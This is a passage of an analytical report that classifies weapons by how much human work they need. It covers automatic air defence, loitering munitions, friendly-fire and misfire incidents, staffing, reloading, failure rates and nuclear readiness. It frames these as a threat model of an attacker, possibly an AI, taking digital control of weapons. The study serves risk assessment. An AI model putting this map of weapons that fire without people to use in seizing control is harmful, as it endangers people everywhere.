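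Navies publish little about that decision. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally run in automatic mode under supervision, since they are the last line of defence and have very little time to react. The land-based version of the Phalanx fires only at incoming projectiles, apparently because a wrong target is more likely on land. The ship-based version can also attack fast boats.

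Since sailors also have to refill the magazine afterwards, the automatic mode covers a few seconds of fighting between two long stretches of handwork.

### How Patriot fires by itself

A Patriot battery defends a large area, so its radar may detect airliners and allied jets as well as enemy missiles. Crews of such systems enter civilian and friendly flight paths and set zones where it should be safe to fire. They update this information during operations, so an automatic air defence depends on its crew more than the term "automatic" suggests.

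IFF adds another check: the battery sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. The system can identify only friends, because an aircraft that does not answer may be hostile or its equipment may have failed.

Patriot's software classifies and ranks the objects on its radar, largely by speed and path. The next step depends on which of two modes the crew has chosen. The psychologist John Hawley, who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both in *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for the Washington think tank CNAS. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch. *Patriot Wars* describes this mode as only slightly more automated than the air-defence system that Patriot replaced. In automatic mode, the operator's role is to intervene if something looks wrong.

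The operator may have little time to review targets. The British Rapier, a shorter-range system, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Russia's S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, more than one person could sensibly review in six seconds.

Militaries limit how they use full automation. The US Navy reserves the fully automatic mode of its Aegis combat system for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each incoming rocket will land and can recommend letting it fall on open ground to save an interceptor.

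After a Patriot launcher has fired its missiles, soldiers need trucks and lifting equipment to replace the empty canisters with full ones.

### Tanks, sentry guns and loitering munitions

Active protection systems leave the least time for a human decision. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile fired from ten metres. No crew could approve a shot in either case, so all 17 models in the SIPRI study run the whole sequence by themselves once somebody switches them on. They can attack only what is flying at the vehicle, and most are mounted on tanks that have crews. Israel's Trophy can also be fitted to an uncrewed vehicle, where it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

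Sentry guns can more easily wait for a human decision. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a turret that can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, to carry out every step without an operator. Customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company says every buyer has chosen that mode, though the software still includes the fully automatic one. The other two models in the SIPRI study, one Israeli and one South Korean, reportedly only alert an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The study's appendix lists both as weapons with autonomous engagement, so the list of Group 1 types is probably a little too long.

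Loitering munitions are the exception to the defensive pattern. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four operational models that could find and attack targets unaided after launch: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli. People choose the search area and the type of target beforehand. The fully autonomous mode seems to be for use against radars, which can be located by their transmissions. When Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016, it reportedly kept an operator in control of each attack.

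American, British and German programmes for similar weapons were cancelled, partly because of controversy over letting software choose targets. The U.S. Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

A Harpy in its canister is hard to classify because it selects its own target, but only after somebody has ordered the launch. It belongs in Group 1 if the launch counts as switching it on, and in Group 2 otherwise. The choice of group matters little for digital capture, because in either case, once the munition is loaded, nobody has to touch it again.

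Whether a weapon is defensive or offensive matters more. An attacker who took over a country's automatic guns and active protection systems would be able to strike only at short range. Longer-range air defences could threaten any aircraft nearby, including the country's own.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that one was British and the other American, and that three crew members died. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

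The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated for ten months. Its full report is classified, but it published a short summary. Patriot was used in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. In the two shootings, the system had identified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

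The Board found three main shortfalls. IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's operating protocol was also poorly suited to the conditions. It was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but over about 30 days the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 allied flights. Training also contributed, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). For 12 years, Patriot control officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and they had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

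The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets, the other nine being missiles. This rate is the better guide to how reliable a decision to fire was. The same two shootings amount to about one for every 20,000 allied flights, which is a better measure of the danger to pilots.

MIT Technology Review interpreted the Board as criticising the Army for deploying too many Patriot batteries. The published summary is milder, and mentions the number of batteries (about 60, including those of allies) mainly to explain why even very unlikely errors could happen. With that many deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot radar could misidentify a friendly aircraft.

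The crews had little left to do. Soldiers had already placed the launchers, loaded them and connected the radar. Once the software had misclassified an aircraft, the main remaining human safeguard was an operator's decision to withhold approval or to step in. The summary does not give each battery's mode at the time, so it is unclear which of those decisions the operators faced. In either case, the crews were at their posts. The shootings show that a staffed battery can go from a wrong classification to a launch with very little human input, but not what an unattended battery would do.

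The Board recommended more operator involvement, with new displays, software and training. But human control can also fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, mistook it for an attacking fighter.

### India's accidental missile launch

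On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan. It took off from Sirsa in northern India and travelled about 200 km, according to Kadidal and Gairola's *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022) reported that the missile was unarmed and hit neither civilians nor a military target. Pakistan did not fire back. A government lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

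Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the Air Force announced that a court of inquiry had instead found human error. Three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal 2022).

One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court, and the Air Force disclosed some of the inquiry's findings in its reply, which Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) dates to 29 March 2024. Before a road convoy set off, its commander was supposed to make sure that the "combat connectors" of all the missiles on the launcher had been unplugged. They stayed attached to a junction box, in breach of a procedure from March 2021. According to The Economic Times, the Air Force told the court that this led to the accidental firing.

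The connector alone did not launch the missile. The Air Force also described actions by an operations officer inside the launch vehicle, with Sharma present as a witness. Sharma says he could not have prevented the launch. He accuses an air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding on-screen warnings, including a bright red one about firing a live weapon. The Air Force denies that the air commodore was responsible for the unit's operations and calls the allegations against him baseless.

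Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Sharma was contesting his dismissal and the Air Force was defending it. The inquiry heard 16 witnesses, which gives its findings more weight than the first statement about a malfunction, but the public knows those findings mostly through the Air Force's court filing. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, argues that the Air Force has struggled to explain the launch satisfactorily and accuses it of releasing only selected information about the crew's conduct. Still, the Air Force had little reason to invent the state of the connectors, since it reflects badly on its own unit.

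If the finding is right, which group a BrahMos belongs to in this report depends largely on whether its connectors are attached. When it is on the road with them detached, somebody has to attach them by hand before it can fire, and that physical step puts it in Group 3. Once they are attached, the missile is a ready round that the people in the launch vehicle could fire without anyone touching it. Routinely detaching the connectors protects against digital capture as well as accidents, because a network intruder could not reattach them.

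It is less certain whether a connected BrahMos belongs in Group 2. To qualify, it would have to fire on a command from elsewhere, with nobody at the weapon. In the published account, the people whose actions mattered were sitting in the launcher. The vehicle's official name, "mobile autonomous launcher", is little help because "autonomous" probably means that the vehicle can operate apart from the rest of its battery.

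The Patriot summary gives the numbers of flights and engagements, so readers can compare the errors with those totals. Outsiders have no comparable figures for the BrahMos. They do not know how many convoys India sends out, or how often crews leave the connectors attached without consequence. Newspapers would probably never report that an officer had noticed a connected missile and unplugged it in time. The launch could have been the only lapse in years of careful practice, in which case nearly all such missiles on the road need manual work before launch, or the one time that a common shortcut went wrong.

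## Staffing and maintenance records: how long weapons work without people

Armed forces and their auditors keep records of ordinary days, not just the days investigated in accident inquiries. These records include how many people work on a weapon and how often it is fit to use, which gives a rough idea of how long weapons would keep working if those people left.

### The people behind one drone patrol

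The U.S. Air Force counts its large armed drones in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps one drone over a chosen area 24 hours a day, all year. This generally takes three drones in the region and a fourth at home for training, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*.

A patrol by Reapers or their smaller predecessor, the Predator, took about 170 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. Time, using figures from a Defense Science Board study of autonomy, reported that a Predator patrol needed 76 maintainers and 52 analysts to search its video. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, counted ten pilots and ten sensor operators. That leaves about 20 people for other work, such as commanding the unit and coordinating missions.

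The numbers in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) add up to a larger total:

| Job | Time and Norton | The Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 76 | 77 |
| Video and signals analysts | 52 | 42 |
| Pilots | 10 | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 14 |
| Everyone else | about 20 | 65 |
| Total | about 170 | 212 |

Most of the difference comes from the last group, in which The Guardian included 39 leaders and 16 weapons-tactics specialists. The newspaper named no source, so its total deserves less trust, but the two counts of maintenance staff almost match. All these figures are at least about a decade old, and the Air Force has since retired the Predator. A Reaper patrol today may need fewer people.

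The Guardian appears to place 55 of the 77 maintenance workers at the airfield where the drones take off and land. The other 22 support the remote crews and analysts, and presumably look after ground stations and computers. So somewhere between a quarter and a little under half of a patrol's staff work on the aircraft by hand, and almost everyone else handles information. An attacker with capable enough software might not need the pilots or analysts, but would still need the mechanics.

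Much of the information work happens before take-off. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, counted more than 30 Air Force career fields behind each drone patrol. Planners find crews, a launch site and ground stations, and pass on the rules for the airspace and for using force. Intelligence staff check that the crew is qualified for the region and brief it on possible targets. Forecasters then decide whether the weather is safe, since these drones handle bad weather less well than fighters or airliners. Many of these steps exist to keep a mission safe, lawful and useful, so an attacker who cared about none of that could skip them.

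A patrol's roster is also much larger than the team for a single flight. Only one pilot and one sensor operator fly the aircraft at any moment. Four or five people working 40 hours each could fill the pilot's seat for all 168 hours of a week, but the Air Force assigns ten because, as Norton explains, pilots also take leave, study and do administrative work.

Official staffing tables can also differ from the number of people at work. In 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 authorised posts, a shortfall of 28 percent, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). Contractors may push the actual number above the official one. Norton found that the Air Force's drone programme used them mostly for maintenance on deployment.

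The Defense Science Board thought the large staff was partly due to poor design. The military had rushed demonstration aircraft into war and used them in ways their designers had not intended. When the automation fell short, commanders added people. The Board expected better software to let one operator manage several drones and help analysts review more video. It also hoped that drones could monitor their own condition, which would reduce the maintenance staff but not eliminate it.

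If each of the 76 maintainers works 40 hours a week, together they work 3,040 hours to support the week's 168 hours of patrol, or roughly 18 paid hours for every hour on station. Some of that time goes on training, paperwork and waiting, so they spend fewer hours working on the aircraft. But deployed mechanics often work more than 40 hours a week.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* found that remotely piloted surveillance aircraft need fewer people per aircraft and per flying hour than crewed ones. An AC-130H gunship carries 14 crew members on every flight, according to Norton, while a Reaper patrol's 20 pilots and sensor operators cover a whole week. Drones fly about twice as many hours a year as crewed aircraft on similar surveillance missions, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*.

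### Aircraft that are out of service

Auditors have better figures on how often aircraft are fit to fly. An aircraft is "mission capable" if it can fly and carry out at least one of its missions, and "fully mission capable" if it can carry out all of them. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the mission-capable rate of American F-35 fighters fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while the fully mission-capable rate fell from 38 to 25 percent. The United States has more than 800 of these jets, so on a typical day in 2025 roughly 350 could carry out at least one mission, and roughly 200 could carry out all of them.

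Rates for other aircraft vary widely. The 2024 fighter rates in this table come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*, and the rate for the whole service comes from Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025).

| Aircraft | Fiscal year | Mission-capable rate |
|---|---|---|
| F-15EX (only eight aircraft) | 2024 | 83% |
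| F-35A, the Air Force version | 2024 | 52% |
| F-22 | 2024 | 40% |
| F-35, all versions | 2025 | 44% |
| All U.S. Air Force aircraft | 2024 | 62% |

At any time, 62 percent of the Air Force's 5,025 aircraft are in service and about 1,900 are not. The combat aircraft inventories given earlier therefore overstate how many could take off on a given day, even with every mechanic at work.

The decline isn't universal. An earlier GAO review found that between 2018 and 2023, rates rose for all the Navy tactical aircraft in its sample and fell for all the Air Force ones. Newer technology doesn't necessarily reduce maintenance work, either. The F-35 has been harder to maintain than earlier non-stealthy jets were at the same age, according to CBO's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*.

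The F-35's problems are mostly physical. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office told GAO that it had too few spare parts, slow repair depots, and too few staff and too little equipment to deal with corrosion. The office wants an extra $13.7 billion through 2031 to raise the mission-capable rate to 80 percent, about half of it for parts and materials. But Air Force officials attributed some of the 2025 decline to new jets that arrived unusable because their software was late, which mechanics could not have fixed.

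Readiness rates can overstate or understate how many aircraft an attacker could use. The F-35 rates cover only aircraft in units' possession, so they leave out jets at a depot and make the fleet look healthier than it is. A mission-capable jet may also have no fuel or weapons loaded. But peacetime units ground aircraft for faults that might not prevent one more flight, and an attacker who did not mind losing the aircraft could perhaps use some of them.

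### Crews for ships, tanks and guns

For Group 4 weapons, the most basic staffing record is the size of the crew. According to SOFX's *Japan and Australia sign four separate defense agreements in single Melbourne ceremony*, Japan's upgraded Mogami-class frigate has a crew of 92, compared with about 300 on the older and larger Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. The frigate has 32 launch cells and the destroyer has 96, so both have about three sailors per cell.

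Very few of those sailors take part in firing a missile. A small team in the ship's combat centre can order a launch, while most of the others run the engines, repair equipment, stand watch or cook. The destroyer could launch its missiles with far fewer than 300 people aboard, but it would become less reliable with each day at sea.

Army crews are smaller and have less slack. An American Abrams tank has a crew of four: a commander, a gunner, a driver and a loader who lifts each shell into the gun. Russian tanks of the T-72 family use a mechanical loader, so they have a crew of three. A towed howitzer such as the M777 usually has a crew of around eight. Fewer soldiers can fire it, but more slowly, because somebody still has to carry the shells. These crews also make the first repairs and do much of the refuelling, cleaning and track-mending between battles.

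### Refilling a warship's launch cells

A destroyer's launch cells can fire with nobody beside them, but reloading them requires a crane. A ship that runs out of ammunition normally sails to a port, where a specialised team reloads it.

Maritime Reporter (2025) described the work of one such team, from a cargo-handling battalion in Virginia. The missiles arrive at an airport or depot, and the team moves them to the pier. It removes the spent canisters from the ship, helps the crew with the seals and lowers full canisters into the cells. Loading takes longer than unloading because sailors first have to set up the system in each cell that carries away the exhaust of a missile fired inside the ship. The battalion has 345 officers and sailors, though it also handles other cargo.

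Loading missiles into a ship's vertical launch cells typically takes ten hours, and a large load takes about two days. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Tests At-Sea VLS Reloading During Command Drills* (2025) reports a consistent estimate of half an hour or more for a single cell. At half an hour each, 96 cells would take 48 hours if loaded one after another. With enough cranes and space, teams can work on the front and rear cells at the same time.

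Sailing to port for new missiles usually takes a ship longer than loading them. During the Red Sea operations, a trip to a friendly port could keep a ship away for up to two weeks, according to TWZ's *Navy's Unwanted Sea Base Ship Will Test At-Sea Rearming Of Warships*. In the Pacific, the nearest suitable port could be thousands of miles away, the Navy Secretary said in a 2024 speech that the U.S. Navy published.

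The Navy once fitted its ships with small cranes so that crews could reload at sea. Sandboxx's *The Navy's plan to keep its warships in the fight* reported that sailors found them difficult to use and that they could not handle larger weapons at all, such as Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Navy removed them. It has recently returned to the idea, with several trials:

- **October 2024:** sailors on the cruiser USS Chosin loaded one empty canister from a supply ship while both were under way. They used a hydraulic device called the Transferrable Reload At-sea Method, or TRAM.
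- **May 2025:** a cargo battalion used a crane to reload the destroyer USS Bulkeley at a site in Scotland, as Buliavac (2025), in *NCHB 5 Executes First-Ever VLS Reload at U.K. Site*, reported. It was the first American reload there.
- **July 2025:** the crew of the destroyer USS Higgins simulated loading one missile from a barge while at anchor off Australia, according to Hale (2025), in *USS Higgins Completes Expeditionary Missile Reload Simulation At Sea*.
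- **Summer 2025:** cargo handlers moved canisters from a crane ship to the destroyer USS Farragut off Virginia. At the rear cells they tried a frame that takes two canisters at once.

Only the Chosin trial took place on moving ships, and it used an empty canister. The Farragut and the crane ship were anchored side by side, according to DVIDS's *NAVELSG Supports High-End Combat Logistics During Large Scale Exercise 2025*. These trials were also small compared with a full load of 96 missiles.

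Progress since then has been slow. After the 2024 trial, the Navy hoped to field TRAM by 2026 or 2027, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test*. A year later, Maritime Reporter said fielding was still two to three years away. TWZ concluded in spring 2026 that the Navy still had no real capacity to refill launch cells at sea. The Navy's 2027 budget request includes money for another demonstration, on a ship built to serve as a floating pier.

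TRAM and the two-canister frame could shorten a warship's absence from two weeks to a few days or less, but crane operators, cargo handlers and the ship's own sailors did the work in all of these trials. Robots that could replace them are a separate development.

Land-based launchers are easier to refill because their ammunition can travel by truck. HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, carries one pod of six rockets and has its own hoist. Its crew of three can swap an empty pod for a full one in minutes if another truck has brought the full pod. Patriot launchers need a separate vehicle with a crane to reload. For both, soldiers guide the load into place and connect it.

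### Missiles that need little care

Engineers call a missile in a sealed canister a "wooden round" because it should need no more attention in storage than a plank. The canister keeps out damp and dirt, the solid fuel needs no topping up, and many missiles use thermal batteries, which stay inert until launch and can last for decades.

The missile itself may remain usable for years without maintenance. Its propellant and seals age, and armed forces test samples or send missiles back to a factory to extend their service life, but aging hardly matters over a few weeks.

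The equipment needed to launch a missile cannot go as long without maintenance as the sealed missile itself. A Patriot launcher needs a radar, a control station, communication links and electrical generators to fire at an aircraft. A destroyer's missile launch cells depend on the ship's power, cooling and computers. If any of these fails, even a missile in perfect condition may not launch.

### How quickly unattended machines fail

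A simple formula estimates how fast that could happen. Suppose a machine fails on average once every M hours and is equally likely to fail in any hour it runs. Its chance of failing in a given hour is about 1/M, so a fraction 1 − 1/M of the machines survives each hour, and (1 − 1/M)^t survives t hours. When M is large, this is very close to e^(−t/M), where e is about 2.718. If nobody repairs anything, 37 percent of the machines still work after M hours, and 14 percent after twice that.

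Published failure rates for weapons are scarce, but the Congressional Budget Office has one for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) reports the office's finding that accidents and other causes destroyed 23 Global Hawks per million flying hours between 1994 and 2019. This gives an M of about 43,500 hours per loss. If a fleet of them could fly for 30 days (720 hours) without landing, the fraction still in the air would be e^(−720/43,500), or 98.4 percent.

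That figure is far too optimistic for a drone that nobody services. The rate counts only destroyed aircraft, all of which mechanics had serviced between flights, and leaves out every leak, worn tyre and dead sensor fixed on the ground. An unserviced drone would have a much lower M, though nobody seems to have published a value. The table shows how much the answer depends on M. Its first two rows use invented values.

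| Average time to failure (M) | Working after 1 day | After 1 week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 79% | 19% | less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 98% | 85% | 49% |
| 43,500 hours (Global Hawk losses) | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

Weapons that depend on several machines fail sooner than any one of those machines. If a launcher needs a radar, a generator and a computer, and each has an M of 300 hours, their failure rates add up to 3/300 per hour. The M for the whole set is then 100 hours, which puts it in the first row.

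Readiness rates don't contain enough information to work out M. The share of time an aircraft is usable equals U/(U + D), where U is the average time it works between faults and D is the average time a fault keeps it grounded. At the Air Force's 62 percent, U is about 1.6 times D, so a typical aircraft works for about 16 days between faults if repairs take ten days on average, but only about three if they take two. Without mechanics, a fleet with two-day repairs would break down five times as fast as one with ten-day repairs, even though both have the same readiness rate.

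The formula also assumes that the machines are running. A parked jet develops faults more slowly than one that flies every day, and a missile in its canister develops them more slowly still. The formula also assumes that machines fail independently, but one power cut could stop every launcher on a base at once.

The effects of weeks of complete neglect are harder to estimate than those of the first day, because armed forces rarely leave working weapons unattended for that long. Their records cover aircraft and launchers that people inspect almost daily. Without that care, some weapons would probably keep working for months, while others might stop within days because of a clogged filter or a flat battery.

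### Fuel, charge and rounds on board

Most weapons in use would reach another limit, such as running out of fuel, before they broke down. Air Force drones often fly for more than 20 hours at a time, according to Norton, but then they have to land for fuel, and a Reaper that nobody refuels is useless soon after that. At the Global Hawk's loss rate, only about one in 2,200 drones would have crashed in the first 20 hours.

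Uncrewed ships can operate for longer, but they face similar limits. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in 2026 the destroyer USS Chafee practised refuelling the Seahawk, an uncrewed vessel, at sea. The Seahawk still relied on a crewed ship for its fuel.

Weapons on land need power even when they stay still. An air-defence radar in the field usually runs on diesel generators, and people have to deliver the fuel. A radar connected to the public grid would not need diesel for as long as the grid worked. Small quadcopters typically fly for less than an hour on a battery, and a drone waiting with its electronics on slowly uses up its charge before takeoff.

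Ammunition also limits an attacker, but it runs out with use rather than with time. For example, an attacker might have 20 launchers with eight missiles each, an M of 100 hours and enough generator fuel for 24 hours. At the start, all 160 missiles are ready. If the attacker waits until just before the fuel runs out, about 16 launchers still work, with about 125 missiles between them. Once the fuel is gone, none of them can fire. An attacker who fires everything in the first hour loses only one or two missiles to breakdowns, but then has nobody to reload the launchers.

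## Nuclear forces: which warheads stand ready and what people must still do

A little over a sixth of the world's nuclear warheads are on missiles that could launch at short notice. Nearly half are in central storage, where people would have to fetch them and fit them to a weapon, and a fifth are retired. These shares are based on the January 2026 estimates in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), prepared for SIPRI's yearbook.

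| Country | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total | Deployed share | On high alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 | 33% | about 2,000, with the United States |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 | 35% | included above |
| China | 34 | 586 | 0 | 620 | 5% | perhaps a few at times |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 | 76% | about 80 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 0 | 225 | 53% | about 40 |
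| India | 12 | 178 | 0 | 190 | 6% | perhaps a few at times |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 | 0% | 0 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 | 33% | 2,100–2,200 |
| Share of world total | 33% | 47% | 20% | 100% | | 17–18% |

The last column is partly inferred, because Kristensen and Korda give a high-alert figure only for the whole world and attribute nearly all of it to Russia and the United States. The one British submarine at sea carries about 40 warheads. If France also has one of its three armed submarines at sea, with a third of its 240 submarine warheads, that adds 80. Subtracting both from the world figure leaves about 2,000 for Russia and the United States.

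Counting retired warheads lowers the share of the total that is on high alert. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States dismantled only 69 warheads in 2023. At that pace, its retired warheads would last until the mid-2040s. If retired US, Russian and French warheads are excluded, about 22 percent of the rest are on high alert.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, gives almost the same figures as SIPRI. It lists about 2,100 warheads on high alert and 3,912 as deployed. The deployed figure is 100 lower than SIPRI's because FAS counts American bombs in Europe separately. The same analysts lead both projects, so the agreement is not an independent check.

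### Deployed and loaded

A deployed warhead is not necessarily on a weapon. Kristensen and Korda also count those stored at bases with operational forces, such as cruise missiles in a bunker near the bombers that would carry them. Their notes on each country allow a split of the 4,012 by location:

| Where the deployed warheads are | Warheads | Share of all 12,187 |
|---|---|---|
| American silo missiles | 400 | 3% |
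| Russian silo and mobile missiles | 892 | 7% |
| American, Russian, British and French submarine missiles | 2,034 | 17% |
| Air bases, off the aircraft | about 640 | 5% |
| Chinese and Indian forces (uncertain) | 46 | 0.4% |

At most about 3,370 warheads, or 28 percent of the total, are on missiles. That is over a thousand more than are on high alert, probably because some submarines are in port. If every American and Russian land-based missile is on high alert, submarines carry only 800 to 900 of the warheads on alert, less than half of their total load.

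As with conventional weapons, the comparison depends on the unit counted. The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, while Russia has about 324 that carry 892 warheads in total. The United States therefore has 55 percent of the two countries' land-based missiles but 31 percent of the warheads on them.

People would have to mount more than 70 percent of the world's nuclear warheads on missiles or load them onto aircraft before those warheads could fly. The world total is therefore only a starting point for questions such as whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, which RAND researchers have studied.

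### From storage to launch

Silo missiles need the least work before launch. The U.S. Air Force keeps its 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos across five states and maintains another 50 empty silos so that crews could load stored missiles into them. The missiles use solid propellant loaded at the factory, so nobody has to fuel them before launch. Five launch control centres, miles from most of the silos, control each group of 50 silos. The two officers on duty in each centre check that a launch order is authentic, then carry it out together by hand. The missiles could launch within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

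Russia's arrangement is broadly similar, though its heaviest silo missiles use liquid fuel that stays in their tanks. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a launch control centre for each missile regiment and reports that an order from President Vladimir Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff.

Loading a missile into a silo takes much longer than launching it. At Kozelsk, a Russian missile field switching to a newer model, crews have loaded only about two a year, partly because builders have to modernise each silo first.

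**Mobile missiles** ride on large trucks. Before launch, a crew drives the truck out of its garrison with a large convoy of support vehicles and raises the missile. At some modernised Russian garrisons, units have had to park support vehicles outdoors under camouflage nets because the buildings for them are unfinished. Mobile missiles fit Group 3 because people at the site prepare each one.

**Submarines** need a crew at all times, which puts the vessel in Group 4. A typical missile submarine has well over a hundred sailors, who run the reactor, steer, listen for other ships and look after the missiles. Several of them take part in any launch. The reactor can run for years, so food and the crew's endurance usually limit a patrol. British patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s but have recently lasted 150 to 200 because repairs to the other submarines ran late. Kristensen and Korda link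 the longer patrols to operating errors, accidents and personnel problems.

American and Russian **bombers** normally carry no nuclear weapons. About 300 American and 200 Russian warheads are at bomber bases, where ground crews would have to bring them out and load them before a flight crew took off. The US Air Force practises this kind of work each April at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota.

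Between 100 and 120 American nuclear bombs are at six or seven air bases in Europe. The U.S. Air Force has custody of them, but at several bases the host country provides the pilots and aircraft assigned to drop them. All these aircraft are in Group 4, and their weapons also require manual work.

**Stored warheads** need the most human work before launch. Pakistan and Israel are thought to keep all their warheads apart from their launchers, and China and India nearly all. Russia does the same with its 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which are for shorter-range weapons. Before any of these warheads could be launched, people would have to release it from a guarded depot, transport it, install any missing components and mount it. In Russia, a separate department of the defence ministry, the 12th GUMO, maintains and moves the warheads, so the troops who operate the launchers do not hold them.

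A country can have nuclear-capable launchers without having warheads, and Belarus may be an example. Russia has sent it Iskander launchers, which can fire nuclear or conventional missiles, and has modified Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Belarus's president claims to have dozens of warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues had found no conclusive public evidence of any by March 2026. Workers were still finishing a rail line and loading platform inside the depot most likely to store them. The aircraft would probably have to pick up their bombs in Russia.

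Loading stored warheads can take years, even for a state with room on its launchers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers from its reserve of long-range warheads in hours or days, but that filling its submarines could take months and changing the warheads on its land-based missiles could take several years.

### The silo missile as a hard case

A silo missile meets the definition of Group 2 exactly, because it is loaded, it launches on a remote command, and nobody is at the weapon. The launch officers are miles away, so their work does not count as a physical step.

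But Group 2 is for weapons that software could fire once they are loaded. With most remotely operated weapons, a program could in principle send the same command as the operator. An officer who turns a launch key is also passing on information, much like a drone pilot who presses a button, but nuclear launch systems are designed to require that it come from a person's hand and that more than one person act. Nothing in the public descriptions supports treating such a missile as one that software can fire.

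The error would also be large, because American and Russian land-based missiles carry up to 1,292 warheads, over a tenth of the world's total. The number in silos is lower, but it can't be worked out from SIPRI's table, which combines the silo and mobile versions of Russia's most common missile, the Yars.

Group 3 does not fit the Minuteman any better. A parked Reaper needs a ground crew before each flight, but a Minuteman can launch within minutes without anyone touching it first. Putting the missile in Group 3 with Pakistani warheads stored in depots would wrongly suggest that it also needs lengthy preparation.

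It is more accurate to list these missiles on a separate line, for loaded weapons whose launch controls require several people to act by hand. Submarine missiles belong on the same line when munitions are counted rather than the vessels that carry them. A destroyer's launch cells are in Group 2 although the ship is in Group 4, and a submarine's missile tubes would also be in Group 2 if the launch procedure were ignored. Together, silos and submarines hold between 2,434 and 3,326 warheads, or 20 to 27 percent of the world total, depending on how many of Russia's land-based warheads are in silos. On the public evidence, no nuclear warhead belongs in Group 1 or Group 2 once silo and submarine missiles are listed separately.

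The conventional weapons that guard the missiles are easier to classify. Each Russian silo complex is getting a new perimeter defence called Dym-2, which includes automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns. Some of the grenade launchers could be Group 1 weapons, depending on how they work, and the machine guns fit Group 2 as long as they are loaded.

Each silo also holds only one missile. After a launch, a crew with heavy equipment would have to bring and install another before the silo could fire again.

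### Plans that change a human step

The clearest planned change is to the American launch crews. The Air Force wants to replace Minuteman with a new missile, the Sentinel. It intends to demolish all 45 sites from which crews now control the silos and rebuild 24 of them, each with a new launch centre. Each site would control 18 or 19 silos instead of ten. If two officers still staff each centre, the number on duty would fall from 90 to 48.

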